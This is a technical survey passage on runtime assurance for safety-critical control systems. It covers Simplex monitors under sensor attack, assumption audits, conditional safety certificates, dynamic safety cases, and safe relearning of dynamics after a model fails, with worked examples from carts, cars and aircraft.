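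*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for Simplex-style systems. It considers a mobile network in which an untrusted learned controller balances the load between cells. Many measurements come from phones, so an attacker who owns phones can distort them. The monitor switches to the fallback only after the plant leaves a chosen trigger region. Without measurement noise, this monitor can keep the plant safe despite q corrupted channels if, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant part of the state. This condition is also necessary if the untrusted controller can push the plant into the states that the channels fail to distinguish.

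Where the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, so a monitor that uses only those readings can't tell them apart. The monitor can still protect the plant by switching to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings is too close to the limit, but an attacker can then trigger the fallback when the plant doesn't need it. In a simulation of six cells with a load limit of 1, a monitor that used the attacker's preferred estimate let the load deviation reach 52.9, while one that considered every consistent state kept it to 0.58.

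Measurements that the attacker could not corrupt made the largest difference. The monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel with two trusted counters inside the base stations, and all six phone-based channels being corrupted with three, because the three counters alone determined the state.

These proofs assume a correct linear model and exclude attackers who alter the dynamics, so they don't cover a plant whose model has just failed. RSimplex does allow the dynamics to change, but it assumes that no sensor fails.

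### A safety layer that uses learned outputs

Designers sometimes add a shared dependence on purpose. In the driving system of *Synergistic Simplex*, a safety layer detects obstacles from the geometry of lidar measurements and brakes if the learned driving system has missed one. An earlier version had no lane information and often braked for obstacles in the next lane. In the new version, the safety layer uses the learned system's lane detection.

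The paper maps which functions supply information to which others. The safety layer may use a learned output only if neither that output nor the learned obstacle detector supplies information to the other, directly or indirectly. For example, it may not use the output of a learned preprocessing stage that feeds the detector, because one error there could affect both layers. As long as lane detection works, the safety layer guards against missed obstacles as it did in the earlier design. If lane detection and the learned obstacle detector both fail, the new design can be riskier than the earlier one, but it is never riskier than the learned system alone.

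In ten simulated runs with a missed obstacle in the next lane, the earlier version finished the route once and the new version finished it seven times. With a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, both versions stopped in time in all ten runs, while the learned system on its own crashed every time.

However, the test for independence only looks for a path between two functions, so functions with a common source can pass it. Lane and obstacle detection count as independent even though they use the same sensor inputs, and one blinded sensor could cause errors in both. The paper excludes this case by assuming that no sensor fails. It also assumes working brakes, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles.

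### Auditing a driving policy and its brakes

Engineers can look for shared assumptions before a system goes into service:

1. They list everything that the primary controller, the fallback and the monitor need to be true.
2. They mark the assumptions that the primary and the fallback share.
3. For each of these, they name an event that would make it false for both.
4. They produce the event in simulation or on a test track and check whether the fallback still works.
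5. They remove the dependence, or redesign the fallback to rely on a weaker assumption.

The table applies this to a learned driving policy with a braking fallback similar to the one in Synergistic Simplex:

| Assumption | Policy needs it | Fallback needs it | Event that defeats both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar shows the obstacles ahead | Partly, as it also has cameras | Yes | Thick spray or a dirty sensor | Add radar to the fallback |
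| The friction coefficient is at least 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Ice | Drive more slowly in freezing weather |
| The brakes deliver the commanded force | Yes | Yes | Loss of brake pressure | Add a separate brake circuit |
| The measured speed is correct | Yes | Yes | Slipping wheels | Measure speed without using the wheels |
| Lane detection is correct | Yes | Yes | Snow over the markings | Brake for obstacles in any lane |
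| The computer has power | Yes | Yes | A power fault | Give the fallback its own computer and supply |
| The road resembles the training data | Yes | No | | |
| Obstacles don't move toward the car | No | Yes | | |

Some remedies greatly reduce performance. In the earlier braking example, allowing for ice instead of packed snow would cut the car's safe speed by about 40%.

The last two assumptions in the table are not shared, but they can still fail together. At a construction site, for example, the road may look unlike anything in the training data while a truck backs toward the car. An audit that compares the lists line by line would miss this, as well as faults like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where programs failed together because of errors in unrelated parts of their code. Marking an assumption as shared also doesn't show how often it will fail, so the engineers still have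 to estimate the shared fraction β.

People can audit only the assumptions they have noticed. An audit of Ariane 5 would easily have found that the two inertial units were identical, but the limit on horizontal velocity was hidden in a function that the flight didn't need. An audit can also miss an assumption because its scope is too narrow. An audit of a single robotaxi could treat remote staff as available, but in the Waymo stoppages many cars needed them at once.

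An audit can also go out of date. ispace changed Hakuto-R's landing site after the lander's critical design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach.

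## Safety certificates and safety cases with conditions checked during operation

A written list of assumptions is more useful if the machine can check some of them while it runs. Suppose engineers have proved that an automated factory cart can stop in time on dry ground. If the cart can detect whether the ground is dry, its computer can keep checking whether the proof applies and rely on a weaker claim when it doesn't.

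### Contracts and safety cases

An assume-guarantee contract states an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component meets whenever the assumption is true. The maker of the cart's lidar might guarantee that it detects every obstacle within 10 m, assuming a clean lens. The maker of the cart might guarantee that it stops before any stationary obstacle, assuming that the lidar detects obstacles within 10 m and that the friction coefficient is at least 0.5. Together, the two contracts guarantee that the cart stops before any stationary obstacle if the lens is clean and the friction coefficient is at least 0.5. On ice, the combined contract is still correct, but it guarantees nothing because the friction assumption is false.

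Developers sometimes have to argue that a system is safe before they have good evidence from its use. Jaradat and Punnekkat's *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* therefore proposes using contracts to check the design assumptions during operation.

A safety case is an argument that a whole system is safe. The new UN rules on automated driving expect one from manufacturers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe a safety case as a structure of claims, evidence and reasoning supporting a top claim, such as "the cart is safe to use on this site". In their method, Assurance 2.0, the lower claims in each step must logically imply the one above. If they only suggest it, a claim is missing or the step is wrong.

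Testing can't replace this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults need much less testing, because n hours without failure then make another 10n likely. That confidence comes from understanding how the system works, so measurements that refute the dynamics model also weaken the case for relying on past hours without failure.

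### Conditional safety certificates

An ordinary certificate covers a fixed design. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for machines that may have to work with equipment their makers have never seen. On a farm, for instance, a baler from one manufacturer may control the speed and steering of another manufacturer's tractor, and nobody can certify every possible pair. A ConSert consists of:

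- guarantees, which are safety properties that the machine can offer, ranked from strongest to weakest
- demands, which are properties that other machines must guarantee to it
- runtime evidence, which consists of yes-or-no checks by the machine itself or by a person on site
- a formula for each guarantee, which combines demands and evidence with "and" and "or"

Safety engineers derive the certificate from the safety case before the machine enters service. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, part of an online book by the German research institute, explains that a top-level goal in the safety case becomes a guarantee, a condition on another machine becomes a demand, and a condition that can be confirmed only during operation becomes runtime evidence.

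When machines connect, software first checks that each demand has a matching guarantee. It arranges the machines in a graph without loops, so no two can rely on each other's guarantees. During operation, a monitor on each machine keeps evaluating the formula for each guarantee and reports the results to the machines that depend on it. The machine then offers the strongest guarantee whose formula is true. If the monitor has no value for a piece of evidence, it treats that evidence as false.

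In the book's main example, a robot arm picks parts from bins next to a person. The arm must be able to stop before anyone can reach it. A laser scanner monitors a zone around the arm, and the calculation assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the zone is 2.5 m deep and the engineers subtract 1.3 m for the scanner's delay, its errors and the length of a person's reach. A person would cross the remaining 1.2 m in 0.75 seconds, so the arm may use any speed mode from which it can stop in that time.

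### Three guarantees for one cart

The factory cart might have a certificate with three guarantees. In each of them, it stops before any stationary obstacle on level ground, and all three require working brakes. The stopping distances leave out delays:

| Guarantee | Top speed | Friction coefficient | Longest stop | Detection of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m/s | At least 0.5 | 6.5 m | Lidar, to 10 m |
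| 2 | 4 m/s | At least 0.1 | 8.2 m | Lidar, to 10 m |
| 3 | 1 m/s | At least 0.1 | 0.5 m | Lidar, or a bumper sensor to 1 m |

The lidar comes from another company, so its range is a demand. The cart checks its brakes, the friction and the bumper sensor itself, and these checks are runtime evidence. If the conditions fail one after another, the certificate changes as follows:

| Condition withdrawn | What remains |
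|---|---|
| None | Guarantee 1 |
| Friction of at least 0.5 | Guarantee 2 |
| The lidar's range as well | Guarantee 3 |
| The bumper sensor as well | Nothing |

A brake failure removes all three guarantees, even if everything else works. The cart still needs a next command, and slowing down by any remaining means is probably the best one, but the certificate doesn't support a claim that this is safe. Designers can add a default guarantee that has no conditions and permits almost nothing, such as one that only allows a stationary cart to stay still, but this doesn't help a cart moving at 8 m/s.

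The result of an invalidation test can also serve as runtime evidence. ModelPlex's model monitor already produces a yes-or-no result, while the confidence measure of Fisac and colleagues would need a threshold to produce one.

### Safety cases that change during operation

A ConSert chooses among guarantees that engineers have already approved. A dynamic safety case, which Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) introduced in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, can change the argument itself. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes a cycle with four stages:

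1. Engineers identify the uncertain parts of the argument and link them to measurable quantities.
2. Monitors collect data on these quantities.
3. An analysis updates the confidence in each claim.
4. Update rules determine the response.

When air traffic exceeds a limit, one example rule removes the branches of the argument that assume light traffic. Another rule gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls too low.

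In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) show how to choose the monitors by going through a safety case element by element and asking what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each one. For a self-driving car's object detector, one trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing. They set it there because the car had comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing, so the trigger can warn engineers before the car breaches the requirement. Other triggers include an unapproved software version and a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months.

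UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such measurements under the name safety performance indicators. Each indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false. Leading indicators, such as uncertain classifications by a detector, can warn before harm occurs, while lagging indicators count accidents and failures.

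Lagging indicators can take years to measure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, with a limit of one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. A fleet with 1,000 operations a day would need almost three years to complete a million. The paper therefore also defines indicators for individual safeguards, such as how often the system fails to disengage a faulty vision network.

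Checks during operation can reveal what Denney and Pai call practical drift. Operators may relax a safeguard to get more aircraft through, see no accidents, and relax another, so the risk rises while the safety record still looks good.

### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0 also records objections to a safety case, called defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, define a defeater as a doubt about some part of the case, such as "this list of hazards is incomplete". Until someone resolves it, that part and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the engineers must change the case and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a minor remaining risk. If the investigation refutes it, for example through a second defeater that challenges the argument for the first, the case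 stands and the original defeater remains as a note for later reviewers.

For the factory cart, a defeater might be "the site may be icy in winter". Bloomfield and colleagues intend defeaters to be active only while people develop or assess the case. They mention a runtime monitor as one possible response to a confirmed defeater, and the cart's friction check would be such a monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's challenges resemble defeaters but stay hypothetical until a monitor finds evidence for them during operation.

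### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of indicators in a driving simulator, where a neural network had to detect traffic cones around construction sites. In earlier tests the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which supported a claim about its performance.

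During the simulated drives, a monitor examined ten camera frames at a time. A frame failed if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. With r passes and s failures, the monitor calculates

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Ten passes give a belief of 0.83. Seven passes and three failures give a belief of 0.58 and a disbelief of 0.25. The method combines these values with the existing confidence in the claim, then applies an extra penalty for failures. Without this penalty, a new problem would be hard to notice because the test record is so large. Adding ten failures to it lowers the estimated success rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%.

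In the simulations, confidence dropped quickly after failures and recovered slowly. It rose gradually in a drive without failures, while a short night drive provided too little evidence for a firm conclusion. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when the same hidden cone appears in all of them. The experiment was about perception, so it doesn't show how well indicators would detect a change in a vehicle's dynamics.

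Other recent work mostly tries to connect the parts. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that existing runtime methods generally make little use of proofs from the design stage, and presents a framework to join the two. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a new method to calculate the probability that a case's claims are true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that continuous operation can produce more evidence than people can handle, and that automatically revising an argument is computationally hard.

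### Updating a claim and controlling the machine

A machine can be about to crash even when its safety case is up to date. When one of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's triggers fires, people assess its effect on the safety case. They may find that other safeguards compensate, or they may limit the vehicles' speed or ground the fleet. This process suits a camera that drifts over months, but a car that has just reached ice needs a response within a fraction of a second.

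That response has to come from a controller. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes an architecture for this purpose. It lets an aircraft use a complex function that nobody has fully verified if run-time assurance, such as the Simplex architecture, keeps the aircraft's behavior within safe limits.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground-collision avoidance system recovered an F-16 in May 2016, after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. No one had to revise a safety case, but the maneuver did depend on the system's model of how an F-16 pulls out of a dive.

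A ConSert is useful here only if the software acts on its result. When the cart switches from guarantee 1 to guarantee 2, the software must also enforce the 4 m/s limit.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A monitor can check only the conditions that engineers gave it. In the robot arm example, the stopping time allows for the heaviest expected load, and a safety engineer confirms by hand that the speed modes are set correctly. If someone attaches a heavier tool, the arm may need longer to stop, yet all the evidence in the certificate can still be true. Schneider et al. accept that ConSerts rely on sound engineering at the design stage and move only the necessary minimum to runtime.

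A systematic search, like that of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, makes omissions less likely. Habli adds that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually existed but was hard to find or had low priority. Engineers can monitor results as well as causes. If the arm measures how quickly it slows down during each ordinary stop, it can detect the heavier tool without a condition about tools. However, the first stop with that tool has to happen when nobody is close.

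### Monitors with assumptions of their own

The monitor that Herd and colleagues tested could count missed cones because the simulator provided the position of every cone. A car on a real road would need another source for those positions, and a second detector might miss the same cones.

A monitor can also detect a change late. The ConSert monitors take a majority vote over recent samples so that a single bad reading doesn't change the result. When the vote covers three samples taken at ten per second, a real change can take 0.2 seconds to register, during which the cart travels 1.6 m at top speed. Fraunhofer IESE acknowledges that engineers can review the monitor's source code but can't yet validate its compilation into machine code.

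The usual argument for trusting a monitor is that it is much simpler than the function it checks, so engineers can examine it more thoroughly. ASTM requires the components of a run-time assurance system to meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment sets. That makes software errors less likely, but the software could still contain the wrong friction limit. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), by Ratiu and colleagues, adds indicators that check the other indicators. The added indicators also depend on assumptions, so they help most if they use different sensors and methods from the ones they check. Treating unknown values as false protects against a sensor that stops reporting, but not against one that reports a plausible wrong value.

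### A correct downgrade that comes too late

Suppose the cart is moving at 8 m/s when it reaches ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. The monitor immediately and correctly withdraws guarantee 1. The conditions for guarantee 2 are true, but that guarantee covers only speeds up to 4 m/s. Slowing to that speed on ice takes 4.1 seconds and 24.5 m, and the cart has no guarantee until then. If an obstacle is 10 m ahead when the cart starts to brake, the cart hits it at 6.7 m/s.

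One remedy is to make the current state part of the certificate. The cart could then use guarantee 1 only while it could still stop on ice within the lidar's range. This would limit it to 4.4 m/s, so the stronger guarantee would be of very little use.

An earlier warning is less restrictive. If another cart reports the ice, this one can slow from 8 to 4 m/s before reaching it, which takes 4.9 m on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The certificate would then also have to require that a warning always arrives at least 4.9 m before the ice. The first cart to reach the ice can't get such a warning from another cart, so it would have to drive slowly or detect the ice ahead with its own sensors.

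## Learning the dynamics again after a model has failed

A cart that has lost its stronger guarantees can keep driving slowly until someone repairs it. To do more, it needs a new model of how it now moves. Estimating this model from fresh data is called re-identification. The data are informative only if the inputs move the cart noticeably, but without a trusted model, nobody knows how far a large input would move it.

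Dual control means controlling a system while learning about it. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) describes methods that explore first and then compute a controller, methods that learn from whatever data normal operation produces, and methods that choose inputs to serve both the mission and the learning. After a model fails, relying on normal operation may not be enough, because a fallback that keeps the machine stationary produces very little useful data.

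### How large a test can be

Consider a plant that starts at rest and responds to an input u as follows:

next x = b·u + w.

The input strength b is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 2, the disturbance w is at most 0.05 in either direction, and the plant must stay within |x| ≤ 1. In the worst case, b is 2 and the disturbance adds 0.05, so the largest safe input is 0.95/2, or 0.475.

Suppose the controller applies this input and measures a response of 0.475. Without the disturbance, the response would have been between 0.425 and 0.525, so b lies between about 0.89 and 1.11. Once the plant is back at rest, the largest safe input is about 0.86, nearly double what it was before the test.

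A smaller test is less useful, because an input u determines b only to within 0.05/u either way. If b is 1 and the disturbance happens to be zero, the results are:

| Test input | Possible values of b afterward | Next safe input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.475 | 0.89 to 1.11 | 0.86 |

Each further test helps less. If the disturbance is zero every time, the largest safe input approaches 0.90, whereas a controller that knew b could use 0.95. At some point, another test isn't worth the interruption. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) therefore let a simulated quadrotor explore only when a calculation verified that exploring would help and would not compromise safety.

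### When the plant cannot wait

The plant above can stay at rest between tests, but an unstable plant can't. Suppose instead that

next x = 2x + b·u + w,

with the same limits on b, w and x, and with no limit on the input. The state is 0.4. If the controller waits for one step and the disturbance is zero, the state doubles to 0.8. The controller then has to push back with at least 1.3 in case b is 0.5, but with no more than 1.275 in case b is 2. No input is safe for both values, and waiting has revealed nothing about b.

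If the controller applies −0.64 immediately, the next state lies between −0.53 and 0.53 for every allowed b. In this plant, the input that keeps the state safe also yields a measurement that determines b to within 0.08, so the following input can bring the state to within 0.2 of zero.

### Safe queries

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) defines exactly when a test is safe. The plant moves from a state x to f(x), where f is unknown but belongs to an initial uncertainty set. In each experiment, the experimenter starts the plant at a chosen state and records its next T steps. The starting state is a safe query if the plant would stay within the safety region for all T steps under every f in the initial set that agrees with the data so far. Experiments can only rule out candidates for f, so the set of safe queries never shrinks.

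For a linear plant, f(x) = A·x, where the matrix A is unknown. Suppose that T is 1, that linear inequalities limit the entries of A, and that the safety region has flat faces of the form hᵀx ≤ c. A query x inside the region is safe if, for every face, the largest value of hᵀAx over all matrices A that satisfy those inequalities is at most c.

Finding this largest value is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. The computer also has to search for x, so it would have to solve a separate maximization problem for every x it considers. It can avoid this by using the linear program's dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. If some permitted choice of the dual's variables gives a value of at most c, then the maximum is also at most c. The computer can therefore search for x and the dual variables together in a single linear program.

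The algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the safe query with the lowest cost, since some starting states may be more expensive than others.
2. If this query is a linear combination of earlier ones, it would provide no new information. The algorithm then mixes in a small amount of a safe state that points in a new direction.
3. It runs the experiment and removes every matrix that disagrees with the result.
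4. It repeats these steps until one matrix remains. If no safe state points in a new direction, it reports that safe learning is impossible.

For a system with n state variables, the algorithm needs at most n experiments. Learning the dynamics would generally take n experiments even without a safety requirement, so safety doesn't increase the number. If the effect of m inputs is also unknown, n + m experiments are enough.

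The algorithm has to use each result to choose the next query. In one example, two state variables must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A are between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries are between 0 and 1. At first, the only query known to be safe is (1, 1). The plant moves to (1, 2), which determines the first row of A but not the second. This result shows that (2, 1) is also safe, and the response to that query, (2, 3), determines the second row. An algorithm that chose every query in advance could safely use only (1, 1) and would never find A.

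Using the results also reduces the cost. Ahmadi and colleagues generated 100 random plants with four state variables, and their algorithm identified each one in four experiments. The total cost averaged −1.22, compared with −0.77 when they chose all the queries in advance. (The costs can be negative, and lower is better.)

### Longer experiments

Longer experiments provide more data from each start, but more can go wrong during them:

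| Steps that must be safe | Experiments needed | How the computer finds safe queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most n | Exactly, with a linear program |
| 2 | Usually n/2, rounded up | Exactly, with a semidefinite program |
| All future steps | Usually 1 | With a semidefinite program that may miss some safe queries |

A semidefinite program is a more general optimization problem whose constraints involve whole matrices. The exact result for two steps assumes that the initial uncertainty set is an ellipsoid. An exact method for all future steps is unlikely to be practical, because deciding whether a starting state is safe forever is computationally hard even if A is known.

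In 100 random examples with two state variables, the average cost was 3.53 for one-step experiments, 1.95 for two-step experiments and 2.02 for experiments with unlimited steps. One-step learning had the highest average cost because it needed two starts.

The result for unlimited experiments requires every remaining matrix to be stable. If even one is unstable, the states that are safe forever form a set without volume, such as a line or a single point, so the slightest error in placing the plant could make it unsafe. In one example from Ahmadi and colleagues, every candidate was stable, but the slowest shrank the state by only 5% per step. Allowing an unmodeled effect of up to 6% of the state made an unstable plant possible, and only the origin remained safe. With a limit of 2% or 4%, a region of safe states remained. Since f may include a fixed controller, an engineer could apply this result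 to an unstable plant if its fallback controller stabilized every remaining candidate.

The method also assumes that each experiment can start from a chosen state. This is realistic for a robot arm on a test bench, but an aircraft in flight has to begin its next test from wherever it is. The version with inputs can still find inputs that are safe for one step from the current state, but these may leave no safe input for the next step, as waiting at 0.4 could in the unstable example.

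Ahmadi and colleagues extend the one-step method to bounded disturbances, measurement errors and some nonlinear plants. In one nonlinear test, the model they fitted to eight measurements had a typical error of 0.085 when they required it to agree with the initial uncertainty set, and 0.257 when they didn't.

### Inputs that distinguish known faults

If engineers can list the likely faults, a test only has to determine which one has occurred. *Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis Using Zonotopes* (Scott, Findeisen and colleagues, 2014) uses one linear model for each possibility, with bounded disturbances and measurement errors. For a given sequence of inputs, each model predicts a set of possible outputs. The method looks for input sequences that keep these sets from overlapping, so that the measured outputs can fit only one model, and chooses the one that least harms other control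 objectives.

Suppose b is 1 in a healthy plant and 0.5 if half of the actuator has failed. With a disturbance of up to 0.05, the two sets of responses stop overlapping once the input's magnitude exceeds 0.2. An input of 0.21 is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart, and it moves the plant by at most 0.26. The earlier test, which had to allow for any b between 0.5 and 2, could have moved it all the way to 1.

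The suitable inputs here form two separate ranges, above 0.2 and below −0.2. Such gaps make the search hard in larger problems. Scott and colleagues show that the search is equivalent to a mixed-integer quadratic program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and that computers can solve this program efficiently. The zonotopes in the title are shapes made by adding line segments together, and they make the output sets easier to calculate. The software library *ZETA* (2025) includes this method and a variant that uses a linear program with whole-number variables.

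Marseglia and Raimondo note that recalculating the inputs after each measurement performs better than applying a whole sequence, but can take too long for many applications. Massa's *Optimal Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* extends guaranteed diagnosis to nonlinear plants.

As with candidate models, the guarantee requires the true fault to be on the list. If the actuator has lost only a quarter of its strength, b is 0.75, and the response to an input of 0.21 would usually fit one of the two models, so the diagnosis would be wrong.

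### Aircraft that learn in flight

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tested whether an aircraft could build its own aerodynamic model in the air. According to *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations*, the project used a modified commercial model airplane and four gliders, two of them with unconventional shapes. Aerospace America reports that the project flew stable and unstable aircraft in Virginia over several months in 2018. Pilots on the ground controlled some flights by radio, and others were fully autonomous. Aerospace America also describes a test in which researchers deliberately put a model airplane into an unstable flight mode. The airplane pitched up and down for less than two seconds and then leveled off by itself, although nobody had given its software an aerodynamic model.

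In *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, Snyder, Bacon and colleagues describe a method in which the computer adds small test movements to the commands for each control surface and records the response 50 times per second. Five times per second, it selects the most useful terms from a prepared list and fits a model to all the data so far. The controller then uses this model to adjust its settings.

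Good control interferes with this process because a controller that holds the aircraft steady also suppresses its response to the test movements, and the computer needs to measure that response. During the development of a glider called Woodstock, the modeling software and the controller each worked well separately, but when they ran together, some control surfaces began to buzz at high frequency. The estimated effects of some surfaces were wrong by 30%, and in some cases by 50%.

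The engineers solved the problem by changing the list of terms the model could use, after making the controller less aggressive hadn't worked. They removed one term that behaved badly outside the range of the data and added others that the aerodynamics required. The list was part of the uncertainty set, and no amount of flight data could have corrected it.

The flights are good evidence that a computer can learn a usable model within seconds, but weaker evidence that it can do so after damage, because the software started with no model rather than one that had suddenly become wrong. The aircraft also needed protection while their models were still poor. *L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly*, a University of Illinois thesis, describes using L1 adaptive control, one of the methods available to RSimplex, to provide this protection.

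### Where a damaged aircraft can still fly

A damaged aircraft also needs a new safe flight envelope, the set of speeds, angles and other conditions in which it can keep flying safely. One way to define it is as the set of states that the aircraft can both reach from steady flight and return from. The computer must estimate the new dynamics and then calculate the envelope for the worst dynamics that still fit the data.

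In the continuous-time scalar plant from earlier sections, dx/dt = a·x + u, a sensor reading of 0.80 at x = 0.8 refuted the original model. If only *a* has changed, that reading, which has an error of up to 0.1, puts *a* between 0.875 and 1.125. With the best estimate, a = 1, the recoverable set would be |x| < 1, but the evidence supports only |x| < 0.89.

Researchers have tested faster but less complete methods in simulation. *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly* (Ornik, Israel and Topcu, 2017) describes a controller that makes small changes in the input to learn how an aircraft responds at its current state. At each moment, the controller then moves the aircraft in the direction that seems best, with a proven limit on how far this choice is from the optimum. The method helped a simulated damaged aircraft avoid a crash, but it can't save an aircraft that has already left its recoverable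 set.

Djeumou and colleagues simulated a Boeing 747 with a damaged horizontal stabilizer, which made its pitch rate erratic. Their controller began with ten samples, taken 0.01 seconds apart, and had to bring the pitch angle to a target. The controller did better than the methods they compared it with, including when the measurements were noisy.

Flight tests have also explored the edges of the flight envelope, where data are most useful and most dangerous to collect. Cao and Hovakimyan report flying NASA's Generic Transport Model, a small jet-powered research aircraft, under L1 adaptive control. The tests supported real-time modeling of conditions in which the aircraft was prone to go out of control. The University of Illinois' *March ’10 Deployment* reports that the research pilot found the aircraft "well controllable" during and after a stall. An adaptive controller can help a pilot collect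 data in these conditions, but these flights don't show that a computer could find a damaged aircraft's envelope on its own.

### A safety margin that follows the model's errors

Another approach keeps updating the model and adjusts the safety margin based on the model's recent errors. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into error bounds.

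Their system can measure the state but not its rate of change, so it can't observe the model's error directly. Instead, it compares the state's recent movement with the movement that the model predicted. The largest mismatch over any part of the last prediction period becomes the score S. The system then updates a threshold q:

- If S is above q, the threshold rises by η·(1 − α).
- Otherwise, it falls by η·α.

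Here η is a step size and α is the acceptable failure rate. With α = 0.1, one rise cancels nine falls, so in the long run the score exceeds the threshold about 10% of the time. The system can't check a prediction until the predicted period is over, so it keeps several thresholds and updates them in turn.

A controller needs a bound on the error at each moment, but q limits only the error's accumulated effect. Cherenson and Panagou derive the bound from q by assuming that the error changes by at most L per second. For small q, the bound is √(2·L·q), which is about 0.63 when L = 2 and q = 0.1.

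The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly between obstacles in changing wind. A neural network learned the unmodeled forces during the flight. With a target of 90%, the bound was correct 98.8% of the time, and the vehicle passed through a narrow gap. An alternative method for estimating the disturbance was correct only 50% of the time, and the vehicle crashed. Without learning, the bound was still correct 94% of the time, but the margin was too wide for the gap.

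The method does not require a known disturbance distribution, but it assumes that the engineer knows L, that the state measurements are accurate, and that the controller always has an action that is safe for the current margin. A sudden failure could violate the limit on L, and a large margin could leave the controller without a safe action.

The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, so the failures could all occur just after the plant breaks. The test flight lasted five seconds, and the system updated each of its ten thresholds only about nine times. For a single threshold, the paper proves that the actual and target success rates differ by at most (B + η)/(η·K) after K updates, where B is the largest possible score. If B is 1 and η is 0.1, this bound is still above 1 after nine updates, so it guarantees nothing, since two rates can't differ by more than 1. Before the first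 prediction period ends, the system relies entirely on a margin that the engineer chose in advance.

### When the primary controller can take over again

The Neural Simplex Architecture uses the original plant model to decide when the retrained network can resume control. After that model has failed, this decision needs a new uncertainty set and a new recoverable set, and the quality of both depends on which data the system uses.

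The Learn-to-Fly software fits its model to all past data, so after a sudden failure, the data from before it would skew the fit. Suppose the software has 3,000 measurements from a minute of healthy flight with *a* = 0.5, and 100 from the two seconds since *a* rose to 1. If all the measurements are equally informative, the fit gives *a* ≈ 0.52 and a recoverable set of |x| < 1.94, but the true set is |x| < 1.

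The system should discard data from before the failure. Since the alarm comes later than the failure, the system should also discard data from just before the alarm, going back as long as the fault could have gone unnoticed. Snyder and colleagues describe earlier work that modeled sudden failures accurately using only a limited window of data. That method needed continual test inputs, because a short window of quiet flight can produce a wrong model. Some older facts, such as a wing's length, may still be useful, but keeping them assumes that the failure did not change them.

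The amount of new evidence needed depends on what the primary controller will do. If it needs to operate up to x = 0.8, the data must show that *a* is below 1.25. Suppose *a* is 1 and the sensor, which can be off by up to 0.1, happens to read correctly. A measurement at x = 0.5 then shows that *a* is at most 1.2, which is enough, while one at x = 0.2 shows only that it is at most 1.5. Averaging many readings helps if their errors are random, but not if the sensor is always wrong by the same amount.

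The data also have to cover the conditions in which the primary controller will operate. Snyder and colleagues warn that models become less accurate outside the range of their data. While the fallback is still in control, a new model should pass an invalidation test on measurements not used to fit it. Trusting a new model too soon is dangerous, as with the quadrotor that computed an overly permissive safe set from ten seconds of flight.

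Hysteresis and a dwell time, described earlier for switching among models, can also keep control from passing back and forth between the primary controller and the fallback. For example, if the fallback takes over when |x| exceeds 0.7, the system can wait to return control until |x| is below 0.4 and a minimum dwell time has passed. The dwell time should be longer than the monitor needs to detect a wrong model. The designer can also double it after each new alarm and require a person's approval after the third.

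### What relearning assumes

Relearning can't begin safely without an uncertainty set, for the reason given in the regress argument. The data that refuted the old model don't provide that set.

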